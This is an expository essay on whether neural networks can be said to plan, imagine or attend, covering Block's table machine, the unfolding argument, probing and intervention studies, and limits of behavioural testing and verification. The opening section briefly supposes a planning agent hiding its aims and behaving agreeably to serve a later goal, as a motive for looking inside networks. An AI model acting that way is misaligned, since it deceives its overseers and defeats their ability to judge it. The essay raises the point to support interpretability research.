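# Attributing planning, imagination and attention to neural networks from their internal states

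## What does it mean to say that a neural network plans, imagines or attends?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical units. Training adjusts the connections between these units until the program does some task well. Researchers and journalists often describe such networks in words from psychology. They write that a game-playing network plans its moves, that an image model imagines a scene, or that a language model attends to one word of a sentence and not another. They usually base these descriptions on the network's outputs for various inputs. But planning, imagining and attending are also processes inside a person, sometimes without any visible action. Experimenters can read the numbers inside a network, so they can ask whether these words also describe what happens there.

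Whether a network plans matters in practice. A network that compares possible futures should handle an unfamiliar puzzle better than one that has only stored a good move for each familiar puzzle, even if the two do equally well on the familiar ones. An agent that works out the consequences of its actions could also hide its aims, behaving agreeably now because this serves a later goal, and its present behaviour might not look unusual.

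People also use facts of this kind to judge whether machines have minds. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, use 206 indicators to estimate how probable it is that various systems are conscious, and attention is among the general features they look for. They point out that outside researchers cannot inspect the internals of the latest models, so much research is about behaviour. Behaviour is weaker evidence than usual with language models because, as Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) explain in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, training makes these models reproduce the observable patterns of human conversation, so imitation is always a rival explanation of what they do. An animal that shows signs of pain did not learn them by copying creatures in pain. Mistakes in either direction can do harm, since people may divert resources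 to machines that cannot benefit from them or mistreat machines that can suffer. Consciousness is a harder subject than planning or attention, but imitation may also explain behaviour that suggests a model plans or attends.

### Inputs, internal states and outputs

At each moment t a network receives an input x(t), a list of numbers that may encode the pixels of an image or the squares of a game board. It has an internal state h(t), which is simply the values of all its inner units at that moment, and it produces an output y(t), such as a move or a word. Two rules connect them:

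h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

y(t) = G(h(t))

The rule F gives the next state from the present state and the input. The network's internal state dynamics are the way its state changes from step to step under F. The rule G gives the output from the state. An observer who sees only the inputs x and the outputs y can observe the input-output mapping, but not F or G. This mapping gives the network's output for each input (or each history of inputs), regardless of what happens in between.

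A simple network might have a single inner unit whose state starts at 0 and follows h(t+1) = h(t) + x(t), where each input x(t) is 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if the state is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, the state becomes 1, 1, 2, 3, and the output switches to 1 after the last input. The first input was also 1, but it left the output at 0 because the state had only reached 1.

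Real networks have far more units. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by the strengths of the connections, and passes the sum through a simple fixed curve. Units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. In a recurrent network, as in the toy case, the state at one step feeds into the state at the next, and some recurrent networks run several rounds of internal computation, or ticks, before each action. In a feed-forward network, signals pass once from input to output without loops, so successive layers take the place of successive moments. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is feed-forward within a single pass, as Chandaria and colleagues note. Its only recurrence comes from feeding each word it produces back in as part of the next input.

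One of the two basic instruments researchers use to study internal states is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from those states. A linear probe takes a list of unit values g, computes a score w_k · g for each possible answer k using weights w_k learned in training, and picks the answer with the highest score. In a box-pushing puzzle, the answer might be the number of targets that are still empty. A probe can also succeed by working out the answer itself when the network has not done so. To guard against this, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also trained probes on the raw input alone and compared the two sets of probes.

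The other method is intervention, in which the experimenter changes the internal state and observes what follows. If the experimenter raises the toy network's state by 1 partway through, its output will switch one count early. A probe can show that a network contains some information, but an intervention is needed to show that later states and outputs depend on it.

### Three senses of "function"

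The word "function" causes a lot of confusion in this area because people use it in at least three senses. Mathematicians use it for a mapping that pairs each input with one output. F, G and the input-output mapping are all functions in this sense, and every network has them. People who test systems more often use it for a capacity that shows in behaviour, such as the toy network's ability to detect the third 1 in a series. Biologists and philosophers of mind often use it for the role that a part or process has within a larger system. The heart's role is to pump blood, and the role of the toy network's inner unit is to keep a running total.

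A second device could have the same input-output mapping as the toy network, and the same capacity to detect a third 1, but use a different process. It could store the whole series of inputs and recount the 1s each time it has to answer, without keeping a running total. Someone who said that it kept one would be wrong about the process, however well they predicted its outputs.

Authors do not always say which meaning of "cognitive function" they intend. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of the comparison between human subjects and a model named Centaur, uses the phrase to mean a capacity, and allows that two systems may realise the same function through entirely different mechanisms. For questions about planning, it is more useful to define a cognitive function as a capacity understood as the job of a process inside the system. Under that definition, two systems that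 share only their behaviour may not share the function. The choice of label matters little, but an argument that switches between the two meanings will seem to prove more than it does.

### Marr's levels and Cummins's functional analysis

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns how those steps are physically realised. Chandaria and colleagues illustrate this with sorting a list of names. Bubble sort swaps neighbouring names until no pair is out of order, while merge sort splits the list into parts and merges them again in order. Both produce the same sorted list, and either can run on a laptop or be carried out by a person with index cards. Marr's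 term "computational" is a little unfortunate, since that level covers the input-output mapping and leaves out the computing. An algorithm determines the input-output mapping, but many different algorithms can produce the same mapping.

One can learn a lot at the computational level alone. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) start from the task language models are trained on, predicting the next piece of text, and infer that a model should do better when the right answer is a common string. They cite a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The analysis predicts this kind of difference without looking inside the model, but it leaves open what steps GPT-4 took to reach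 either number.

The word "plans" describes a network at the algorithmic level. Saying that a network finds good moves describes its mapping from inputs to outputs, and adding that it does so by planning makes a claim about the steps in between. The evidence for those steps may have to come from units and connections, at the lower implementation level, where Ku and colleagues place methods such as interventions on unit values. We then need an account of how facts about units can support a claim about steps.

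In *Functional analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that we explain a capacity of a complicated system by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how they work together. A textbook chapter, *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, sets out the method in three steps. The analyst first specifies the capacity, only as an overall input-output mapping. The analyst then divides it into an organised set of simpler sub-functions, and divides those into simpler ones still. Finally, the analyst shows that some physical mechanism carries out the simplest sub-functions. This last step answers Gilbert Ryle's objection that if we explain remembering by a process of storing and a process of retrieving, we then have to explain both of those, and so on without end. The regress stops only at sub-functions that causal laws can explain.

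Colour vision shows how long the last step can take. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz analysed it into three kinds of detector, sensitive to red, green and blue, with some overlap. His analysis accounted well for colour blindness and experiments on colour mixing, although he admitted there was no anatomical basis for it. In the twentieth century, physiologists finally found cone receptors in the retina that respond to light as the theory required.

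*Planning with Brain-inspired AI* (Arakawa, 2020) lists what planning requires: representations of the current situation, the goal, the available actions and their results; an evaluation of those results; a search for a route to the goal, with backtracking when a route fails; working memory for what the search has already covered; and enough attention to stay on task. In order, such components form a workflow, the sequence of internal steps that makes up a cognitive function. To say that a network plans is to claim that steps like these occur in its internal state dynamics and help cause its choice, and even a long table of its inputs and outputs would not include them.

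Neuroscientists already explain some capacities in this way, according to *Mental machines*, a paper in the philosophy of biology. They divide a capacity into functions, describe each one mathematically, and match the descriptions to the dynamics of neural systems. The paper's main example is perceptual decision-making, in which one sub-function adds up evidence until the total reaches a threshold. Researchers have looked for a matching rise in the firing of neurons in a brain area called LIP, but whether those neurons behave this way is still hotly disputed. Experimenters can use a clear functional analysis to decide what to look for, but the analysis may still be wrong for the system they are studying.

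### Working definitions

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They say an agent plans if it forms such plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. An agent that represented a future route but acted from habit would not be planning by their definition, because the route would not influence its actions. Nor would an agent that carried out the first route it formed without evaluating it.

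This definition is less strict than some older ones, which require the agent to consult an explicit model of its environment. Bush and colleagues dropped that requirement because they wanted to study a model-free agent, which learns from reward and is not given a model of its environment or a search procedure. Their definition is also less strict than Arakawa's list, which includes search and backtracking. Psychologists often use the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of discs and pegs, to test planning. Arakawa has doubts even about this test, because someone who knows the recipe can make the right moves without searching or planning.

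Guez and colleagues took a different approach earlier, in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). They asked what planning is, and whether a definition should exclude an agent that has no explicit model but acts as a planner would. They tested the agent's behaviour, measuring how well it did on puzzles with an enormous number of possible layouts and how well it generalised after training on a small set. They concluded that it showed many of the behavioural characteristics of planning. This finding concerns a capacity and does not yet establish the process that Bush and colleagues define, since learned rules of thumb might produce the same results.

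Imagination is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, revised January 2026) describes imagining as representing something without aiming at how things actually and presently are. It also reports serious doubt that any one component of the mind does everything we call imagining. Kendall Walton could not say what all cases of imagining have in common, and Bence Nanay would replace the term with "mental imagery" in scientific work. A mental image is roughly a perception-like representation triggered by something other than the matching stimulus, such as a tune running through one's head in a silent room.

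We might say that a network imagines when it constructs a representation of some object or situation that its present input does not supply. The definition needs to require construction because a network can also merely retain what it received a moment ago. The toy network's running total, for example, is not in its present input, but nobody would call it imagination.

Attention is easier to define, though psychologists have complained about the term since the 1890s. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science starts from William James's description of the mind taking possession of one of several possible objects, and withdrawing from the others, in order to deal with it effectively. Everyone agrees that attention involves selection, but on this account the subject must also select a target in order to respond to it. The light-sensitive cells of the retina select by wavelength, which is not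 attention. A network attends, in the working sense, when it selects some of the available information for further processing and the selection guides what it does next. A network whose connections always ignored the edges of an image, whatever the task, would be more like the retina. Transformers contain parts that engineers named "attention", but the name doesn't show whether they do what psychologists mean by the word.

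### Shibata's "function emergence"

The idea that functions such as attention might arise in a network without being built in is older than the recent literature suggests. Katsunari Shibata, then at Oita University in Japan, had pursued it for about twenty years when he reviewed the results in 2017. He objected to what he called "function modularization", in which engineers divide intelligence into modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. His objection was that they must then decide in advance what passes between the modules, which they could do properly only if they already understood the whole. Shibata preferred to connect raw sensor signals to motor commands through a neural network and let reinforcement learning, which trains by reward and punishment, shape everything in between.

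*Functions that Emerge through End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Shibata, 2017) reports that layered networks without loops learned image recognition (one small robot learned to push a box, with reward only while it pushed), colour constancy, camera movements that help recognition, and reaching with an arm. Recurrent networks learned functions that extend over time: memory, prediction, exploration, communication, and selective attention in a network with no special structure for it.

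In the prediction experiment, an agent had to catch a moving object that often became invisible at random. Its network received 832 visual signals and a reward for a capture. Nobody told it how to predict the motion, or even that prediction would be useful. After training, the agent moved to the front of its range, waited, drew back with the object as the object came close, and caught it. When the object changed direction unexpectedly, the capture came slightly late. An engineer's solution would have had separate stages to estimate the motion, predict the position, choose a capture point and follow a path to it. The agent behaved as one would expect of something that predicts. This is evidence of a capacity, but it does not show whether any internal state represented the object's future position. For some other functions, including colour constancy, Shibata did examine what the trained network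 represented internally.

He observed that it is difficult to decide what the inputs or outputs of the higher functions are, which bears on how anyone could check such claims. In recognition, an image goes in and a category comes out, but thinking has no such specification. He meant this as a reason for training the whole system at once, but it is also a problem for anyone who hopes to define thinking by its input-output mapping.

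Shibata also remarks that an emergent function has no clear location in the network, and is "just a label for us to understand through our consciousness". A modest reading is that the process has no sharp boundary and spreads over units that also do other work. Such a process can still have steps that an experimenter can find and disturb. This reading fits well with what Shibata writes just before, that he speaks of functions rather than representations because what emerges includes the processing that leads to a result. It fits better than the stronger reading, that there is no fact about whether a network attends or predicts, only a convenient way of talking.

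The list did not include "thinking", which Shibata had not seen emerge. By thinking he meant something that needs a chain of several internal state transitions. In a second 2017 paper, *New Reinforcement Learning Using a Chaotic Neural Network for Emergence of "Thinking"*, he proposed that exploration grows into thinking through learning. In *Dynamic Reinforcement Learning for Actors* (2025), he tested a new learning method on two tasks and urged other researchers not to develop it further because of the danger. He also wrote that he still had not accepted any function acquired through reinforcement learning as thinking.

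Two months after that paper, Bush and colleagues reported that a model-free agent of the kind Guez and colleagues had introduced forms and revises plans several moves long in its internal states. This looks very much like the multi-step process Shibata had found missing in 2017. It may not satisfy him, because he now asks for transitions that continue without any external trigger, as when a person thinks with eyes closed and ears covered. The agent observes a puzzle board as it works.

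## Why does identical behaviour not show which process produced it?

Guez and colleagues judged their puzzle-solving agent by how well it played, and Bush and colleagues later looked inside an agent of the same kind. Further tests of play might not have made the later study unnecessary, however many were run. Suppose someone knew an agent's complete input-output mapping. Nobody knows this for a large network, but it is the most that behavioural evidence could provide. If two different processes could produce that mapping, knowing it would not show which one the agent used.

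The device that keeps a running total and the device that recounts its stored inputs behave identically but use different processes. They may be too simple, though, to persuade anyone who thinks that rich behaviour does show which process produced it.

### Block's table machine

Conversation is about as rich as any form of behaviour. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* began by addressing a weakness in this proposal, which is that human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking up key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block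 therefore removed the judge and considered defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Because this definition requires only the capacity, it includes people who are paralysed or who choose to act stupid.

Block then described a machine that satisfies the definition. English has finitely many words, so there are finitely many strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour. In his example, a very large team of programmers goes through them all and stores in the machine every string that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until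 the hour is up. Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though its replies are always sensible.

Block concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. He claims only that this rules out at least one kind of process, a very simple search through an enormous memory, and he admits that he cannot say what "richness" of processing intelligence requires. Intelligent beings need not all work alike. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds ran on quite different principles from ours. It also doesn't matter that other people thought of the machine's replies, since the machine would be just as stupid if its tapes had come into being by a cosmic accident.

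The verdict on the machine still depends on a judgement about the word "intelligent" that an opponent can reject. The corresponding argument about planning is stronger because it relies on a definition rather than an intuition. Suppose a table lists the move that a planning agent would make after every possible history of a puzzle. A machine that looks up its moves in this table plays exactly as the planner does. By Bush and colleagues' definition it does not plan, because it forms no sequence of future actions and predicts no consequences. The argument shows only that such a machine is possible, and gives no reason to suspect that any particular network works like a table.

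### The unfolding argument

A similar argument applies to recurrent and feed-forward networks, which, unlike Block's machine, people do build. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) start from the known mathematical result that, given enough units, either kind of network can approximate any input-output mapping as closely as one likes. For any recurrent network, there is therefore a feed-forward network that matches its behaviour that closely. They call converting the recurrent network into the feed-forward one "unfolding".

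The toy network that keeps a running total shows how to do this directly. To handle its first four inputs, we can build a network with four layers of one unit each. The first unit holds the first input, and each later unit adds the next input to the previous unit's total. On the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 the four units hold 1, 1, 2 and 3, the same totals that the toy network's single looped unit holds in turn. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The price of knowing how a network computes* that the same method is exact for networks of on-off units with random noise, provided that the units update together and independently. A network of n units that runs for T steps becomes a feed-forward network of n(T+1) units, whose final states have the same probabilities as the original's.

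These two ways of making a feed-forward copy have different consequences for a claim about process. The layer-by-layer copy goes through the same states as the original in the same order, with successive layers in place of successive time steps. If a recurrent network planned by comparing routes over several time steps, its layered copy would compare the same routes, and would count as planning too, even without loops. The general theorem shows only that some feed-forward network has the right outputs, and that network may reach them by quite different steps.

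Both routes have limits. A copy built for four inputs has no layer for a fifth, so it matches the original only over a fixed span of time. Doerig and colleagues note that feed-forward versions also often need many more neurons. Even if a suitable network exists, training may never find it. As a practical example, Doerig and colleagues cite two systems that played Atari video games at a superhuman level, one feed-forward and one recurrent. But two players can get similar scores with different moves, so this example is much weaker than the theorem.

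Doerig and colleagues aimed their argument at theories of consciousness. Recurrent processing theory holds that a visual stimulus becomes conscious when later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a quantity, φ, that measures roughly how much of a system's influence over its own past and next states would be lost by cutting it in the least damaging way. Any feed-forward network has a φ of zero. Our evidence about who is conscious of what comes from people's reports, or from measures known to go along with reports, and a report is an output. A feed-forward copy of a person's brain would give all the same reports, yet on either theory it would be unconscious. If we believe the reports, the theories are false, and if we dismiss the reports, no experiment could count against the theories. Herzog, Schurger and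 Doerig (2022) defend this reasoning against its critics in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. They add that integrated information theory draws its axioms from first-person reports that would be untrustworthy if the theory were true.

The unfolding argument depends on a premise that does not apply to planning. Doerig and colleagues hold that we cannot use brain activity as an independent sign of consciousness, because how brain activity gives rise to consciousness is what we want to find out. But we have already specified which internal steps count as planning, so finding those steps, or finding them missing, is direct evidence about whether a network plans. The argument therefore gives us a reason to look inside the network, without showing that looking would be useless.

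*No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2021) defends theories of consciousness that refer only to functional states, meaning states defined by their place in the pattern of inputs, outputs and transitions. One example is a tollbooth mechanism with eight states, built once with feedback and once without. The internal code 100 in the first version has the same place in the pattern as 111 in the second, so a theory of this kind treats the two alike, and the existence of a version without feedback is no objection to it. This defence seems right. On Ganesh's reasoning, however, any two machines with the same mapping from inputs to outputs share their functional states. After the inputs 1, 0, 1, a device that keeps a running total of the 1s and a device that recounts them each time would both be in the state "two so far", although only the first has a unit that holds a 2. Functional states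 in this sense are too coarse to settle whether an agent plans, so one has to examine the steps between input and output.

### Two small networks with the same input-output law

In their clearest example, He and colleagues built two systems small enough to calculate exactly. The first is a recurrent network of four units. At each step, every unit computes the parity of the other three, switching on if an odd number of them are on. The units are noisy and get this right with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The second system is a feed-forward chain. The experimenter sets the first unit's starting value, and after that the unit is on or off at random with equal probability. Each later unit copies the one before it correctly with probability 0.697. In both systems, the input is the value given to unit 1. The experimenter reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 of the recurrent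 network and from unit 3 of the chain.

To see why they behave alike, write "off" as +1 and "on" as −1, so that parity becomes multiplication. Each unit of the recurrent network then takes the product of the other three, times a noise term that is −1 when the unit errs. After two steps unit 1 is the product of units 2, 3 and 4, and each of those was a product of three starting values. Unit 1's starting value turns up three times in the result and the other starting values twice each. Since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, the others cancel:

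output = input × noise

In the first system, the average of the noise is the product of 2p − 1 over the four reliabilities p, which is 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70, or about 0.155. The chain has two links, each with an average of 2 × 0.697 − 1 = 0.394, and 0.394² is also about 0.155. In both systems, the output equals the input with a probability of 57.8%, whatever the other units were doing at the start. No number of such trials would give evidence about which system was in the box, even though φ is 0.28 bits for the first and zero for the second.

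Recording one interior unit is enough to distinguish the two systems. One step after the start, unit 2 of the chain is a noisy copy of unit 1, while unit 2 of the recurrent network is a noisy parity of units 1, 3 and 4. An experimenter who sets all the starting values and records only one interior unit can expect odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, even if the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

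The two networks behave identically only at a delay of two steps. At other delays, the output probabilities of unit 1 of the recurrent network and the next unit along the chain differ, by up to 0.477 after one step and 0.074 after three. Someone who could vary the delay could therefore distinguish these two systems by behaviour alone. The unfolding theorem guarantees a matching feed-forward network for any other delay, but each one matches only at its own delay. He and colleagues conclude that behaviour cannot decide between implementations, but that it is a mistake to infer that nothing else can.

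### Trained networks that do the same task differently

He and colleagues also tested whether networks that nobody had designed to differ could behave identically while working out the answer differently. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six inner units, to read six binary digits and report at each point whether the number of 1s so far was odd. Only 64 such sequences exist, and every network reached 100% accuracy. To find which units carried the running answer, they used interchange interventions, which replace part of the internal state with the values it takes on another input. If the network then gives the answer appropriate to the other input, the replaced units carried it. The smallest set of units that passed this test more than 90% of the time had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

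They also examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model with 144 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text). The runs differed only in a random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data. One task used sentences that mention two people, repeat one name, and stop at a point like "John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is the other name. All ten models got this right 91 to 99% of the time. By the same 90% standard, one head was enough to carry the answer in two models, while four models needed two heads and three needed three. In the last model, no pair was enough, and the smallest set the search found had five heads. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one model and 23.6% in another.

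The arrangement also shifted within a single training run, in a way that accuracy alone would hardly have shown. From step 20,000 to the end of training, one model's accuracy stayed between 94 and 100%, while the share of prompts on which its best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

The ten models do not behave identically, since their accuracies differ, and nobody has compared their outputs on every text. Counting heads also does not identify an algorithm. One model may use three heads to do what another does with one, and the count can change with the threshold. These results show that models with similar accuracy can carry the answer in different parts of the network, but not whether the ten models also took different steps to reach it.

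The preprint *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) comes closer to comparing processes, and cites the unfolding argument as a reason to test them directly. It models a system's next state as A times its present state plus B times the outside input, so A captures how the system evolves by itself. The closer A's largest eigenvalue is to 1, the more slowly a disturbance dies away. In a control experiment planned in advance, recurrent and feed-forward networks performed the same task with matched accuracy, and this eigenvalue distinguished them, most clearly when no further input followed the evidence. The measure can mislead, however, as it gave about 0.5 for an artificial feed-forward chain whose true value was zero.

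### The case for judging by behaviour

Behaviourists reply that this misunderstands what words like "plan" and "think" are for. We learned to apply them by watching what people do, and we still apply them without examining anyone's brain. Gilbert Ryle held that when we judge a performance intelligent, we are asking about "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents", not about causes. Michael Dummett thought that if a Martian or a robot behaved in the ways essential to a speaker, we could credit it with knowing the language as rightly as we credit a human being, however different its internal workings.

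In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar recently defended a related position, that cognitive properties are input-output properties of the brain and its internal wiring matters only because it supports them. Pelczar argues partly from evolution. Natural selection favours brains for their cognitive traits, including the capacity for planning. But it favours them first of all for the useful behaviour they produce, and how a brain makes its body behave depends only on how its outputs depend on its inputs. So the cognitive traits must be input-output traits. Pelczar accepts that a body run by a gigantic set of spreadsheets would therefore have a mind just like yours if the spreadsheets mapped inputs to outputs in the right way. Each sheet would list, for every possible input, an output and the next sheet to open.

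Pelczar responds to the objection that such a machine's responses are all written down in advance. He asks you to suppose that a demon wrote out the possible states of your brain before you were born, and now moves your brain from each state to the next by consulting the notebook. Surely, he argues, you would still have beliefs and desires. That may be right, but your brain would still be going through its usual states, whereas the spreadsheet machine skips them and goes straight from input to output. The story shows that it doesn't matter who or what moves a system from one step to the next, but not that the steps can be left out.

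Pelczar also considers the objection that a table is hopelessly inefficient, and replies that an animal that spends more energy keeping its temperature steady is still regulating its temperature. That is true because "regulating temperature" describes a result, but the dispute is about whether "planning" describes a result or a way of reaching one. If we use "planning" for the capacity, the evolutionary argument is reasonable. We would then need another word for comparing possible futures before acting, and we could not tell from the mapping whether an agent does that.

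*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a different reply to Block, accepts that the table machine is unintelligent but tries to explain this by a fault in its linguistic behaviour rather than by its processes. An obvious candidate is the time limit, since a machine stocked with replies for one hour has none for the second. Block had anticipated this objection. People have limits too, and no one could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. For any length of test that a person could complete, a long enough table is possible in principle, just as a deep enough feed-forward network is possible for any span of time.

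The most practical objection is that the table would be too large. By a rough estimate that Block discusses, an hour's conversation would require about 10^1500 stored strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block reports that Daniel Dennett put a form of this objection to him in 1978. In Block's account, Dennett holds that the capacity to reply sensibly is intelligence, provided that the system avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each added step multiplies the resources needed. No real machine could rely on the full table, so one that converses flexibly must be doing something cleverer. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) likewise tries to accommodate both the philosophers' objection in principle and the strong sense that passing the test would mean something.

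Block replies that Dennett's proviso is already a condition on internal processing, so adding it concedes the main point. He adds that a definition of intelligence has to hold for possible machines as well as feasible ones. He also doubts that the proviso would exclude all the right cases. A machine that computed what your neurons would do next, and moved a robot accordingly, might need no explosive search. Block finds it at least arguable that such a machine would not be thinking, though he admits he has not argued this fully.

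The objection from size does count against a lookup table. When a network of modest size handles an enormous variety of situations, we can be confident that it has not stored an answer for each. But many other processes remain possible. The parity network and the chain are both tiny, and the ten Pythia models are all the same size. In a game-playing network, the serious alternative to planning is a set of learned rules of thumb, which can be compact and can work well in positions the network has never encountered. Flexible play in new positions therefore makes memorisation less likely, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the network compares futures or follows good rules.

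Behaviourists are right that if we knew a network's whole mapping from inputs to outputs, knowing the process behind it would not improve our predictions of what that network would do. We would already know how it would handle every unfamiliar puzzle and whether any situation would make it stop behaving agreeably. Knowing the process would still help us predict what happens when someone alters the network. For example, an experimenter can change the toy network's output by raising its running total, but the recounting device has no stored total to raise. When we don't know the whole mapping, knowing the process is also one of the few guides we have to how the network will respond to inputs that nobody has tried.

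## Could a network be tested on every possible input?

So far we have supposed that someone knows a network's complete input-output mapping, which is possible for a very small network. A network with 20 inputs, each 0 or 1, has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a computer that runs a thousand of them per second needs less than 18 minutes. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, tested some networks this way. In their benchmark, language models build, repair and analyse small networks by working directly on the weights. In one task, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had to write a network that reads a string of bits. The graders then ran the network on every possible string, 65,536 in the largest version.

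The number of possible inputs soon becomes too large to test them all. In a box-pushing puzzle, a square can be a wall, floor, a target, a box, a box on a target, the player, or the player on a target. There are 7^64, or about 10^54, ways to fill an 8-by-8 board with these seven kinds of square, and about 10^46 of them have exactly one player. Testing those at a billion boards per second would take about 10^37 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. An 84-by-84 image with 256 grey levels has 256^7056 possible versions, or about 10^16,992.

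If a network has memory, its output can depend on the whole history of its inputs, so the tester has to try every possible history. For d inputs with k levels each, there are k^(dT) histories over T time steps. The 20 binary inputs that took 18 minutes to test have about 10^60 histories over ten steps. Even a single history can be too long to watch. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani built networks of about 20 units that run without any input, and in one of them an output took 26,966,815,349,760 steps to repeat, while a permitted run lasted 1,024 steps. Astra calculated periods like this one from the weights, by finding the network's internal counters and working out when they would coincide.

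Nearly all of those images are meaningless static, so a tester could try only the inputs the network will receive in use. That helps when the inputs come from a narrow and well-known source. But part of the reason for asking whether a network plans was to predict what it does in unfamiliar situations, and nobody can list those in advance.

### Inputs that vary continuously

Some inputs, such as the angle of a robot's joint, can take any value in a range, so no finite set of tests can cover them all. To conclude anything about the values between those tested, a tester has to assume that the output cannot change too fast as the input changes.

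Suppose a network has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and that moving every input by at most r changes the output by at most L × r. A tester divides each input's range into ten equal parts and tests the centre of every resulting cell. Every point is then within 0.05 of a tested centre in each input, so if L is 1, the tester knows the output everywhere to within 0.05. This takes 10^d tests, which is 100 for two inputs and 10^20 for twenty. The tester also can't learn L from the tests, because the output might be steeper between the tested points. One can calculate a safe value of L from the weights, but that requires looking inside the network.

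The hidden behaviour need not even be steep. Consider this rule, which a small network can compute exactly:

output = max(0, 1 − 2 × (|x_1 − 0.5| + ... + |x_d − 0.5|))

The output is 1 when every input is 0.5, and it never changes faster than 2 per unit of any single input. It is above zero only where the inputs' distances from 0.5 add up to less than 0.5. With d inputs, that region takes up 1/d! of the input range, which is half for two inputs but 1/479,001,600 for twelve. A tester who tried a million random input combinations on the twelve-input version would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing a nonzero output. Testing the midpoint would reveal the region in this example, but a designer could put it anywhere.

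Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani used the same idea in a harder form. Their networks had 12 inputs and at least six hidden layers of 64 units, and each network's largest output lay on a narrow spike that random inputs miss. In one instance, the spike reached about 11.4, while the output elsewhere stayed below 6. Astra found the maximum in all 20 instances by analysing the weights, and it usually ran the network only once, to confirm the answer. In general, a network can have behaviour that no feasible test using only inputs and outputs would find.

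No digital computer accepts a continuous input. A number stored in 32 bits has at most 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion, so a tester could try them all on a network with one such input. With two inputs, this would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second. With twelve, there are about 10^115 combinations, a finite number but too many to test.

### Proofs that cover every input

Someone who can read the weights may be able to prove a fact about all inputs without testing each one. Most of the theory concerns rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. While the same units stay active, the network computes a linear formula plus a constant, because each active unit passes on its sum and the others contribute nothing. The formula changes only when a unit switches on or off, so the function from inputs to outputs consists of flat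 pieces joined at their edges.

In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) describe a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three units each. Six units could have 64 on-off patterns, but only seven occur, and the network uses just three formulas: 0, −x and −y. Within any region of inputs where a single formula applies, three well-placed tests would determine that formula. But a tester who sees only outputs does not know where these regions are, and a network with s units may have up to 2^s patterns.

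Verification tools try to prove that the output stays within stated limits for every input in some region. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to search for a counterexample by guessing which units are on. Each guess, combined with the region and the forbidden output, gives a list of linear equations and inequalities, which a standard method called linear programming can solve quickly. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no guess yields one, the output stays within the limits throughout the region. But there may be exponentially many guesses. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, which means roughly that a right guess is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

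The switching makes verification difficult. If every unit passed on its weighted sum unchanged, a single linear program would be enough, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026). *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that with ReLUs, verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Two networks have the same mapping if the difference between their outputs is zero for every input. Stargalla and colleagues show that this is easy to check for networks with one hidden layer. Each unit bends the mapping along one flat boundary, so a program can go through the boundaries and check whether the bends cancel. With two or more hidden layers, the problem becomes as hard as verification, because later units can remove a bend in some places but not others.

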